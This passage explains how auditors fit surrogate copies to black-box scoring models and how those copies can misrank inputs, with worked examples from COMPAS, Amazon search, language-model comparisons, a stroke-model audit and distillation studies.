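| Experience minus age | 1 | −0.26 to 2.26 |
| Experience plus age | 1 | 0.80 to 1.20 |

The difference between the two coefficients can be positive or negative, so the ranking of the two inputs is not settled. The sum of the coefficients varies far less, because the records contain many people who are high or low on both inputs and very few who are high on one and low on the other. Laberge and colleagues would leave age out of the partial order because its coefficient can have either sign. An audit of age discrimination needs more than this, because the regulator also needs to know the coefficient's upper limit of 0.64.

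Laberge and colleagues also tried the method on the sale prices of 1,446 houses, using additive models with curves for four of the inputs. They built the curves from straight, quadratic or cubic pieces, and no version had a significantly lower test error than the others. Fidelity therefore gave no clear basis for choosing a version, but the choice affected how many comparisons the analysis could report. As the tolerance grew, the version with straight pieces lost comparisons fastest and the quadratic version lost them slowest. They chose the quadratic version and looked for a tolerance they could raise slightly without losing the comparisons they reported.

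The paper calls the chosen tolerance negligible relative to house prices, but models within it valued the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, at between $40,000 and $83,000. The best-fitting model lowered its estimate for that house because it had no garage, but some other good models gave garage area the opposite sign, so it dropped out of the partial order. Overall quality and first-floor area remained at the top.

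Laberge and colleagues removed one input from each strongly correlated pair before fitting, because they expected such pairs to make the models disagree more. An auditor can't safely do the same. If the auditor removes age because it is correlated with experience, the partial order will contain no comparisons involving age, and the regulator may have asked for one.

### The dispute over age and race in COMPAS

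The roles of race and age in COMPAS scores are a public example of this problem. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, a linear model for the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to the scores from Broward County. It concluded that African American defendants received higher scores even after it controlled for criminal history and sex. ProPublica divided age into three broad groups, so the regression used the same age effect for everyone in a group.

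Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, repeated the regression on slightly different data and also found a large, statistically significant coefficient for race. They dispute what it means, arguing that COMPAS scores vary with age along a curve that three age groups can't represent, so the race coefficient may include part of the effect of age.

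The lowest raw score at each age should show how the score depends on age, assuming that the score adds up separate terms and that a criminal record never lowers it. Under those assumptions, the minimum should come from people with no earlier record. The developer's guide gives a formula in which age has a fixed weight, so the minimum scores should lie on a straight line, but they lie on a curve. For the violent score, the minimum falls by about 0.205 points a year up to age 22, by 0.070 a year from 22 to 35, and by 0.026 a year after 48.

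Suppose a regression puts everyone under 25 in one group, where the black defendants are 20 years old and the white defendants are 21. By this curve, the black defendants would score 0.2 points higher because of age alone. The regression has no term for age differences within the group, so it would attribute the 0.2 points to race.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. The table gives the RMSE in raw points.

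| Method | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violent score, without race | Violent score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Adding race lowered the error in all eight comparisons, but only by 2 to 3 per cent. Rudin and colleagues infer that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. They point out that an accurate model that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS depends on it. By the same reasoning, COMPAS could depend on race even if a model without race is accurate. The range that Fisher and colleagues computed for race and sex, 1.00 to 1.56, is compatible with either no reliance or modest reliance. Cynthia Rudin co-wrote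 both studies.

The age groups also can't explain every finding about race. Tan and colleagues fitted a full curve for age, and their copy still assigned more risk to African Americans than the recorded outcomes warranted. Rudin and colleagues object that COMPAS uses questionnaire answers missing from the public data, so a copy can shift the effect of those answers onto age or race. Their models left much of the remainder unexplained, and they acknowledge that outsiders can't verify their reconstruction.

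ProPublica's wider concern about racial bias still applies after the correction for age, because both analyses hold criminal history fixed and so leave out any influence race has through it. Fisher and colleagues note that prior misdemeanour convictions may act as a proxy for race because arrest rates differ between groups. Rudin and colleagues say they could find the flaws only because ProPublica published its data and code.

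Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the developer, Northpointe (now equivant). They wrote that the formula in the guide was a "clearly informal description" for practitioners, and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker quote the reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) and read it as a sign that COMPAS may transform age nonlinearly. The reply therefore gives some support to their curve, although Jackson and Mendoza reject their use of the guide as a technical specification.

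Several of the developer's other objections have merit. Rudin and colleagues had subtracted the curve, then compared models with and without age to test whether the remainder still depended on age. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that both versions included age at first arrest, which is correlated with current age. Removing current age might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly even if the remainder still depended on it. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.

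Jackson and Mendoza also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relation between criminal history and the general score. This weakens their original finding that the score hardly depends on criminal history, and shows that how an auditor codes an input can affect how important that input appears.

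The two sides also disagreed about how many variables COMPAS uses. Rudin and colleagues had described it as based on up to 137. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, written about a different study, had already said that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and are not predictors in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent score uses at most 26 of them.

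Jackson and Mendoza, writing for the developer of COMPAS, say that every agency using it has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues reply that the people being scored don't have this access. If Jackson and Mendoza are right, an agency could compare the proposed age curve with the actual one, which neither ProPublica nor Rudin and colleagues could do.

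## Inputs the model uses but the records lack

In the earlier examples, the lender's records listed every input its model takes, but public records on COMPAS lack most of the inputs to its scores. Rudin and colleagues used the developer's documentation to count the questionnaire items they could compute from the data. They had 4 of the 26 items behind the general score and 11 of the 26 behind the violent score. They had none of the 12 items on work and education, which feed both scores, and none of the 10 on substance abuse. A copy can't use an item missing from its records, but it can use recorded inputs that correlate with that item.

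### How age takes over the effect of savings

Suppose a black box scores people on their payment history, p, and their savings, z:

f = p + 2z.

The records contain p and age, a, but not savings. All three have mean 0 and variance 1. Age has a correlation of 0.6 with savings, and p is uncorrelated with both. The black box doesn't use age. But the best linear estimate of savings from the records is 0.6a, so the linear copy with the smallest error replaces 2z with 2 × 0.6a:

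g = p + 1.2a.

The residual, 2z − 1.2a, has a variance of 4 × (1 − 0.36) = 2.56. The black box's output has a variance of 5, so R² is 1 − 2.56/5 = 0.49.

| | Payment history | Age | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient in black box | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean squared change in black box | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Coefficient in copy | 1 | 1.2 | not recorded |
| Mean squared change in copy | 2 | 2.88 | not recorded |

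The copy ranks age first and omits the input that matters most to the black box. In the earlier example of experience and age, a better copy existed and would have ranked the inputs correctly. Here the misleading copy is the best linear one that can be fitted to the records.

The methods described so far don't expose the mistake. Age and payment history are uncorrelated, so conditional redrawing gives the same result as ordinary redrawing. Refitting the copy without age lowers R² from 0.49 to 0.20, which makes age look essential. Comparing many good copies doesn't help either, because every linear copy whose error is within 10 per cent of the lowest gives age a coefficient between 0.69 and 1.71.

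Panin's test also gives the wrong answer. Age has an index of 0.59 in the copy, which exceeds E² = 0.51, so an auditor would conclude that the black box uses age. The theorem requires all inputs to be independent, including the unrecorded ones. The auditor can check that age is unrelated to payment history, but not that it is unrelated to savings, which are not recorded.

An unrecorded input can also hide the influence of a recorded one. If the black box were p − 1.2a + 2z, the part of the savings effect that the copy attributes to age would exactly cancel the effect of age itself. The best linear copy would be p alone, so age would appear to have no influence.

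### Why more records don't help, and how far a high R squared does

Adding records makes the age coefficient more precise but doesn't correct it. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.5 with 100 records and from 1.17 to 1.23 with 10,000. If the inputs are normally distributed, a more flexible copy doesn't help either, because no function of p and a predicts savings better than 0.6a. The COMPAS copies fit this pattern, since neither more records nor a random forest noticeably reduced their error.

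Statisticians call this distortion omitted variable bias. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, developed tools for judging its size in a regression. For a linear copy, the shift in the coefficient of a recorded input has the size

√(k × r² / (1 − r²)) × (RMSE / s).

Here k is the share of the residual's variance that the unrecorded input explains, r is the correlation between the unrecorded input and the recorded one, and s is the standard deviation of the recorded one. Both r and s are measured with the other recorded inputs held fixed. In the example, k is 1, r is 0.6, the RMSE is 1.6 and s is 1, so the shift is 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.2.

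*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes k = 1, where the omitted variable explains the regression's whole residual, as an extreme scenario. In an audit it is the normal case, because the unrecorded inputs together account for the whole residual if the black box is deterministic and the copy's model class is right.

A high R² limits the distortion because it means a low RMSE, which is one of the two factors in the formula. If the black box gave savings a weight of 0.29 instead of 2, R² would be 0.95 and age's coefficient in the copy would be 0.17, far below that of payment history. But the other factor, r/√(1 − r²), has no upper limit. The next table keeps the weight of savings at 2 and varies the correlation between savings and age.

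| Correlation of age with savings | Coefficient of age in copy | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.98 |

The copy with the highest fidelity is the most wrong about age because age has become an almost perfect substitute for savings. *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits* (2009) likewise concludes that the bias depends more on how strongly the omitted variable is linked to the recorded one than on how much variance the omitted variable would explain, although analysts measure that link less often.

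The auditor can't measure r without the missing input, but can calculate how large r would have to be to overturn a finding. In the example, a correlation of 0.6 between age and the unrecorded inputs could account for age's entire coefficient, and a correlation of 0.12 would be enough to bring age level with payment history. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of causal inference, describes how researchers compare unobserved variables with observed ones to judge whether such values are plausible. It lists the use of subject knowledge for this purpose as an open challenge.

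### Testing for missing inputs with real outcomes

Tan and colleagues devised a test that can detect some missing inputs. It compares the copy's errors with those of their second model, which predicts real outcomes.

Suppose drug use raises both the COMPAS score and the actual risk of reoffending, but the records omit it. If a defendant's drug problem is worse than the recorded inputs suggest, the copy will tend to underestimate the score and the second model will tend to underestimate the risk. Both models err in the same direction for the same people, so their errors should be positively correlated.

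The table gives 95 per cent intervals for three measures of correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the errors follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only the order of the errors.

| Score | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| Lending Club | 0.00 to 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Stop-and-Frisk | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
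| Chicago Police | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

Only COMPAS has correlations clearly above zero, and Tan and colleagues infer that its records probably lack important inputs. Two of the Chicago intervals lie just above zero, but the researchers consider this little evidence that anything is missing.

A correlation near 0.1 doesn't show how much of the score the missing inputs account for, because it also depends on how well those inputs predict the outcome, and reoffending is hard to predict from any inputs. The correlation could be this small even if the missing inputs account for much of the variance that copies of the score leave unexplained, which may be half the total.

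For the same reason, a correlation of zero doesn't show that the records are complete. In the example, savings explain four-fifths of the variance in the score, but the test would find no correlation if savings were unrelated to the real outcome. An auditor may be looking for this kind of input, which changes people's scores without predicting anything relevant. For example, the test can't rule out that inputs unrelated to default caused some of the error in the copies of Lending Club's grades.

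The test also requires outcomes, which many records lack. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The score can also affect the outcome. If a judge detains a defendant because of a high score, the defendant has less opportunity to reoffend, which could weaken the correlation.

A positive result can also come from an interaction that affects both the score and the outcome. If neither fitted model can represent the interaction, their errors may correlate even though the records are complete. This explanation is less likely for COMPAS, since random forests can represent interactions but fitted its scores no better.

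### Two readings of a protected attribute's influence

Missing inputs matter most when the copy's output depends on a protected attribute. The black box may use the attribute itself, or it may use an input that is correlated with the attribute but missing from the records.

Suppose one lender takes 3 points off every woman's score. Another ignores gender but adds half a point for each hour an applicant works per week. The second lender's records omit working hours, and the women in them work on average 6 fewer hours a week than men whose other recorded inputs are the same. Copies of both models would score women 3 points lower than men whose other recorded inputs are the same. A woman who wrote "male" on the form would gain 3 points from the first lender and nothing from the second.

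Both copies correctly describe the average gap between men and women with the same recorded inputs. The mistake is to treat that gap as the effect of changing gender alone. Only the first lender would break a rule against using gender as an input. A rule against unjustified differences in outcome could apply to both, and the second lender might then have to show that working hours predict repayment.

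The influence found by perturbing the copy depends on which columns the auditor has. In the redlining case that Adler and colleagues describe, a copy that has the postal code can reproduce the decisions without race. If the records omit the postal code, the copy assigns much of the postal code's effect to race. Adding that one column can move race from the top of the ranking to the bottom, even though the lender's decisions have not changed.

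COMPAS may be a case of the second kind. ProPublica reports that the scores are not based on a question about race, but that the developer's formula for predicting future crime includes education and whether a defendant has a job. Rudin and colleagues expect the items missing from the records to correlate strongly with race. The race effect in a copy is therefore weak evidence that COMPAS uses race, which is one reason for the dispute over race's role in the scores.

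A black box can use race, or be biased by it in other ways, even when the copy's curve for race is flat, so Tan and colleagues infer too much when they treat a flat curve as a sign that it does neither. A penalty for one group and an unrecorded input that favours the same group can cancel out, as age and savings did above. A flat curve also leaves out any effect of race that passes through recorded inputs such as income.

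The copies gave the right answer in two cases where the records seem nearly complete. The Chicago data have 16 inputs, of which the police department says its model uses eight. The copy relied on those eight and gave no importance to the others, which include race and sex. The model of real outcomes did use the other eight, so they carried information about shootings that the copy could have picked up by mistake. The Stop-and-Frisk formula is a stricter check because its weights are public. Its copy, given 40 inputs, recovered the correct weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other inputs zero.

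### The Markup's audit of Amazon search

The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021) describes an audit by journalists who lacked many of the platform's inputs. They could run any search on Amazon, but they couldn't change a product's brand or sales to see whether its position in the results changed. To study those inputs, they had to fit a model to the results Amazon returned.

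In January 2021 they ran 11,342 popular searches from addresses in Washington, D.C., without logging in. They kept the 3,492 whose first page included a product from one of Amazon's own brands or a brand sold only on Amazon. After removing paid listings, they compared the first and second products on the same page, which gave 1,415 pairs. They trained a random forest of 500 small trees to predict which product in each pair Amazon had placed first.

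The forest had seven inputs, including a random number that served as a control. It chose the right product in 73.2 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. To rank the inputs, the journalists retrained the forest without each one in turn.

| Input removed | Accuracy (%) | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon brand or exclusive | 63.5 | −9.7 |
| Number of reviews | 69.9 | −3.3 |
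| Star rating | 71.9 | −1.3 |
| Shipped by Amazon | 71.9 | −1.3 |
| Among the most-clicked products | 72.2 | −1.0 |
| Random number | 72.3 | −0.9 |
| Sold by Amazon | 72.4 | −0.8 |

Brand clearly comes first. A forest that used brand alone was right 70.7 per cent of the time, so the other six inputs together added only 2.5 points. The lower half of the ranking is much less informative. Removing the random number lowered accuracy more than removing "sold by Amazon" did, and accuracy varied between test rounds with a standard deviation of 2.6 to 4.7 points.

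"Sold by Amazon" comes last in the table, but on its own it predicted the order in 61.5 per cent of pairs, better than any other input except brand. Amazon sells nearly all of its own brands, so a forest without this input can use brand instead.

The Markup acknowledges that Amazon probably also uses sales, clicks and return rates, for which it had little or no data. It left out price because package sizes differ. If Amazon's products sold better or cost less than rival products, a search engine that ignored brand could still rank them higher, and the effect would appear in the forest as an effect of brand. The number of reviews is only a crude substitute for sales, so including it doesn't rule this out.

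The search pages provide better evidence that brand matters directly, and the journalists could see it without fitting a model. Of the Amazon products in the top spot, 83.9 per cent carried the label "featured from our brands", and the code behind those listings marked them as sponsored. Positions with that label appear to be reserved for Amazon's brands, whatever their sales.

Amazon did not dispute the data or the analysis, and it declined to answer dozens of specific questions. Its spokesperson, Nell Rona, wrote that the company does not favour its store brands in search and that the labelled listings are "merchandising placements", which it does not consider search results. She was objecting to the choice of output, not the ranking of inputs. Without those listings, only about one in six of the Amazon products in the top spot would remain, and brand might matter much less. But Amazon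 placed them in the grid that its own code marks as search results, so the journalists had good reason to count them.

The US Federal Trade Commission later made a similar allegation in an antitrust lawsuit, according to The Markup's *Amazon Ranks Its Own Products First, FTC Lawsuit Says* (2023). It alleged that Amazon biases its search results toward its own products even when it knows competing products are better.

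## Experiments that compare a copy's influences with the original's

The Markup's journalists couldn't check their random forest's ranking of inputs against that of Amazon's algorithm. To measure the error in a copy's ranking, researchers need either the original's formula or the ability to query the original. A few studies have had one or the other.

### Two scores with known inputs

Tan and colleagues tested their method on the Stop-and-Frisk score, which gives 3 points if the officer saw a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. They scored 126,457 police stops in New York from 2012, and the copy they fitted to those scores recovered all the weights.

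This test was about as easy as possible. The researchers computed the scores themselves, so the records contained no noise and included every input the formula uses. The formula is also a weighted sum, which the copy can represent exactly. A linear copy has 41 unknowns (40 weights and a constant) and 126,457 exact equations to determine them. Correlation between the inputs can't shift the weights here unless one input is an exact combination of others.

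The Chicago Police score was a harder test because its formula is not public and the copies did not fit it exactly. The copy picked out the eight inputs that the department says it uses, but the department doesn't say how they rank, so a copy with those eight in any order would have passed. The records also contained all eight, so race or sex could not have absorbed the effect of a missing input. On COMPAS, where copies fit badly and inputs are missing, nobody outside the company has a true ranking to compare with.

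### Eleven language models on the same questions

Chlenski and colleagues made a much larger comparison, using language models they could query, without fitting any copies. They wanted to know whether an open model, whose weights anyone can download, can stand in for a closed one that users reach only through a company's interface. They compared all 55 pairs of eleven models from four families (Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini). They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't give users the probabilities the method needs.

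The main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 passages, each with a true-or-false question. The output was the log-odds of "true" against "false". The researchers deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, for a total of 27,516 deletions, and recorded how much the log-odds changed. Deleting a sentence serves the same purpose as redrawing an input on a loan form. A prompt has no fixed columns, so each prompt has its own ranking of sentences.

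For the median pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.718 between their log-odds and 0.451 between the effects of deleting sentences. The correlation was higher for the log-odds in all 55 pairs. Two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters agreed most closely, at 0.956 for the log-odds and 0.826 for the effects of deletions. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for the effects fell to 0.168.

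Random variation in the closed models' answers explains almost none of this disagreement. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five times and calculated that, with this variation alone, the squared correlation for any pair could still reach at least 0.913.

Some of the agreement has little to do with the text, because deleting the question moves almost any model away from its answer. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled one model's results among sentences with the same role and position in prompts where both models had given the same answers. The median squared correlation was still 0.175 after shuffling. For sentences in the passage alone, it was 0.017 with shuffling and 0.404 without, so 0.404 is the better measure of agreement about content.

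### Holding the answer fixed

Part of the gap between 0.718 and 0.451, which seems to show that models agree on answers much more than on reasons, comes from the way the first figure is calculated. Suppose two models give log-odds that average 5 when the right answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false", and half the questions are of each kind. Each model's log-odds vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the two models' variations are unrelated. The squared correlation is 0.64 over all the questions but zero among the "true" questions alone, because the models' log-odds are related only through the right answer.

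The effect of a deletion is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the average log-odds for "true" or "false" questions largely cancels out. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison separately for each kind of question.

| Questions | Log-odds | Effects of deletions | Pairs in which log-odds agree better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
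| Right answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Right answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

The gap narrows because agreement on the log-odds falls, while agreement on the effects barely changes. In the last two rows the gap reverses, partly because those rows include only questions on which both models' log-odds have the correct sign. This removes much of the range over which the log-odds could have varied together. The models agree on every answer in those rows, so the remaining variation in their log-odds mostly reflects how confident each model is. The reversal therefore doesn't mean that models agree on reasons more than on answers.

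The same could happen with a lender whose scores fall into two clusters. A copy that put every applicant in the right cluster would have a high R² even if it explained none of the differences within each cluster.

Agreement on outputs is still useful for choosing a stand-in. Across the 55 pairs, the rank correlation between agreement on log-odds and agreement on effects was 0.94. An auditor who picked the open model with the closest outputs would usually also get the one with the closest influences, but wouldn't know how close those influences were.

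### Other tasks and another kind of change

Chlenski and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other benchmarks. In ANLI, which has three rounds, a model must decide whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In WinoGrande, it must choose which of two options fills a blank in a sentence. RACE contains reading-comprehension questions from exams, each with four possible answers.

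| Benchmark | Log-odds | Effects of deletions |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 0.531 | 0.308 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 0.443 | 0.265 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 0.520 | 0.291 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 |

The values for ANLI and RACE use a version of the squared correlation that covers several outputs at once, so they are not comparable with those for BoolQ and WinoGrande. Within each row, the log-odds agree better than the effects. This was true in 360 of 385 comparisons between pairs, counting BoolQ both with sentences and with single words. The researchers held the answer fixed only on BoolQ, so clusters may also explain part of the gaps on the other datasets.

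The figures for ANLI are the least reliable. The closed models return only the 19 most likely next words or word fragments, and on ANLI this list lacked 13.5 to 51 per cent of the label scores, depending on the model. The researchers filled the gaps with a value just below the lowest one observed. On BoolQ, they dropped incomplete cases instead. Filling the gaps there in a similar way would have lowered the median for the effects between open and closed models from 0.404 to 0.165.

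Agreement also depends on what the auditor changes. On 400 ANLI questions, Chlenski and colleagues tested ten alternatives to the general instructions at the start of the prompt. The log-odds of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 under the new instructions had a squared correlation of 0.840, but the changes in log-odds caused by the new instructions had a squared correlation of only 0.095. A stand-in that responds to deleted sentences much as the original does may therefore respond quite differently to other changes.

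### Which sentence comes first

A few large effects can dominate a correlation between effects, so it doesn't directly compare rankings. Chlenski and colleagues also computed rank correlations within each prompt, and the median pair had an average of 0.406. Even the original's ranking isn't fully stable. Two runs of GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.953 for the effects but a rank correlation of only 0.869, because the order of sentences with almost no effect changed between runs.

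The top of the ranking is more reliable for some prompts than for others. The researchers compared Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open stand-in for GPT-4o, with GPT-4o itself, and sorted the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the third of prompts where this dependence was strongest, the two models had the same most influential sentence 82 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent in the rest. In that top third, picking a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29 per cent of the time, and picking the one that shared the most words with the question would have matched it 63 per cent of the time.

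The sorting uses only the stand-in, so an auditor can do it without querying the closed model. It raised the match for all six closed or remotely hosted models in the study, and also worked with a small Llama model instead of Qwen as the stand-in. Sorting by the stand-in's confidence in its answer did not raise the match for any of the six; a model can have high confidence in an answer that no single sentence supports.

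Most of the questions in Qwen's top third were ones it answered "true", where one sentence in the passage often states the answer. A "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, and deleting a sentence can't reveal that. When the closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, which may be when an auditor most needs the two to match, they shared the most influential sentence only 40 to 49 per cent of the time, even in Qwen's top third.

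Chlenski and colleagues recorded attention, the weight that a model's layers give to each part of the prompt. Averaged over layers, attention had a median squared correlation of 0.904 between open models but only 0.002 with the effects of deletions in another model, so inspecting the stand-in's attention could not replace measuring those effects.

### Planted faults in stroke models

Zhiyu Liu and Xinyu Yang, in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used models much closer to the lender's. They trained eight models on 25 facts about each stroke patient and made three faulty versions of each model. A faulty version either underestimated the risk of a subgroup, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or added an abrupt step at an arbitrary value of an input. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which had planted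 faults.

Astra's copies reached the average R² of 0.976 given earlier, and it found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on one model, a logistic regression for death in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are). This was the smallest reversal in the study, as the disorder's average effect on the log-odds in the clean model was 0.29, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the other reversed factors. Astra copied the logistic regressions most faithfully, with an average R² of 0.995, so high fidelity for that type of model did not ensure that Astra would report a weak input's reversed effect.

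Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 655 missed a threshold they had set in advance. Most of the 655 described something real but smaller than the threshold, or true only for some patients. The other 164, or 15 per cent of the checkable reports, described something that Liu and Yang did not find in the model. They suggest that some of these may hold only for a particular patient profile that Astra had made up. Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted fault.

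It is hard to say how much of this success came from query access, because no run gave Astra the records alone. The human analyst's average R² of 0.959, from outputs for real patients, is roughly what an auditor with records could achieve. But Astra's copies also had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, so queries may not account for the difference in R². Access to the weights added little. For the two networks where Astra had them, the average R² was 0.951, compared with 0.947 through queries.

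Querying the model mattered more directly for testing a suspected fault. To check a reported step, Liu and Yang's program moved one input across the cut-off, kept the others fixed, and averaged the change in the model's output. This required queries because records don't contain the altered patients. To check a suspected subgroup, the program needed only the outputs for a set of patients, which are already in the records.

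Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 faults through queries, without a language model. They knew the three kinds of fault when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra's instructions also named the three kinds, so the result may not carry over to faults that nobody has described in advance.

Liu and Yang did not compare a copy's ranking of the 25 inputs with the original model's, although they had the access to do so. The comparison would have shown directly how wrong a copy's ranking can be at an R² of 0.976.

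### Distilled and extracted models

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher, usually to save computing costs. Model extraction builds a copy by querying a service, often against the owner's wishes. In both cases the original is available for comparison, but most of this research compares only outputs. *Cutpurse* (2026), a study of extraction from tabular models, defines success as agreement between the copy's and the original's predictions on held-out data. Some of the services it considers return a ranking of inputs with each answer. The attacker uses that ranking to decide which inputs to vary, but the copy doesn't have to reproduce it to count as a success.

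*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student's retained score should not be the default evidence that distillation has worked, because students and teachers can differ in ways the score doesn't measure.

In *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) distilled a 152-layer image-recognition network (the teacher) into a 34-layer one (the student) under five settings, and studied which parts of each picture influenced the result. The students' accuracy ranged from 71.6 to 74.0 per cent. When training relied mainly on the true labels, the student still picked out roughly the right region of the picture. But in all five settings its fine-grained attribution was worse than that of the baseline without distillation, and giving the teacher's outputs more weight lowered both accuracy and the match on regions. The region and attribution scores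 are for maps of pixels, so they don't translate into a rank correlation between a handful of inputs.

*Transforming In-Vehicle Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) is closer to a tabular audit. It reports average SHAP values (a widely used estimate of Shapley values) for teacher and student models that detect attacks on a car's internal network. For the field that identifies each message, the teacher's average was 0.35 and the student's 0.28 in one comparison, and 0.42 and 0.33 in another. In the seven comparisons it describes for this field, the student's value was between 79 and 83 per cent of the teacher's. If every input shrank by the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same and only the sizes would be wrong, as with the earlier copy that halved every influence. Values for one field can't confirm that every input shrank equally, and side-by-side averages don't measure how well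 the rankings agree.

An average over all inputs is even less informative. *Explainable Multi-Loss Distillation Framework for Efficient and Interpretable Shrimp Disease Text Classification* (2026) compares students trained with different measures of mismatch from the teacher. The student with the largest average SHAP value was not the best classifier, and the average doesn't show which words ranked highest for any student.

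Hemenway and Wolfe ranked the measurements by applying SHAP to their random forests. They compared the top-ranked measurements with the rubric that human graders use, and found a strong match for the trait Expression and a weak one for Conventions. A match with the rubric makes the ranking plausible, but the language model may grade by other features that correlate with those in the rubric.

Saves and colleagues test the ranking itself in their work on engineering simulations, using normalised discounted cumulative gain. The usual form of this measure divides the original's importance value for each input by log₂(place + 1), where place is the input's position in the copy's ranking, and adds up the results. Dividing this sum by the total for the original's order gives a score of 1 when the two orders match.

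This score can be high even when the ranking is bad. The lender's true influences are 12, 9, 6, 3 and 1. Compared with these, Copy A from the first section scores 0.95, and Copy B, which wrongly puts gender second, scores 0.96. A copy that reverses the whole ranking still scores 0.64. Saves and colleagues add that the SHAP values for the comparison should ideally come from the simulator itself.

Another approach tests an explanation by its predictions. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) uses cheap language models to explain expensive ones and reports cutting the cost by up to 88 per cent. Each explanation is a small surrogate fitted around one prompt. The paper measures fidelity by how well the surrogate predicts the expensive model's output on altered versions of that prompt. A surrogate with a small average error can still rank two words of similar influence in the wrong order.

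Of these studies, Chlenski and colleagues make the fullest comparison of rankings with an original, using ready-made language models. For copies fitted to a tabular model, the closest equivalent is Adebayo's experiment with artificial linear models, because it scored the rankings against a known order using Kendall's tau.

Changing how the copy is trained may reduce the distortion. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026) cites an experiment in which copies adopted more of the original's mechanisms when training included Jacobian matching. This method trains the copy to match both the original's output and how fast that output changes with each input. These rates of change are close to what an auditor wants to measure, but calculating them requires either the original's weights or its outputs for slightly altered inputs.

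## Checks that need only the records

An auditor with neither the black box's weights nor query access can't train a copy to match its rates of change. But the records may contain some of the results that queries would have returned. If two past applicants differ only in gender, the difference between their recorded scores is the black box's own response to a change of gender.

### Matched pairs

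The auditor searches the records for pairs of applicants who agree on every input except the one under study. For each pair, the auditor subtracts the difference between the copy's scores from the difference between the recorded scores, which gives the change in the residual. The error in the input's influence, as measured on the copy, can be no larger than the root mean square of these changes, because the triangle inequality applies to matched pairs as it does to altered applicants.

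*Floodgate* (Zhang and Janson, 2020) gives an identity for what matched pairs measure. Let z be all the other inputs, and let u and v be two values of the input under study, drawn from people who share z. For a deterministic black box, half the mean of (f(u, z) − f(v, z))² equals the mean squared error of the best prediction of f made without that input. Matched pairs therefore measure the same quantity as conditional redrawing, but on the black box itself.

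In the earlier example, the black box scores applicants on experience alone, experience and age have a correlation of 0.95, and the copy 0.4 x₁ + 0.6 x₂ ranks age first. Matched pairs would give these root mean square differences:

| | Same age, different experience | Same experience, different age |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.44 | 0 |
| Copy | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The first row puts experience first and shows that age has no influence, so the auditor would reject the copy's ranking.

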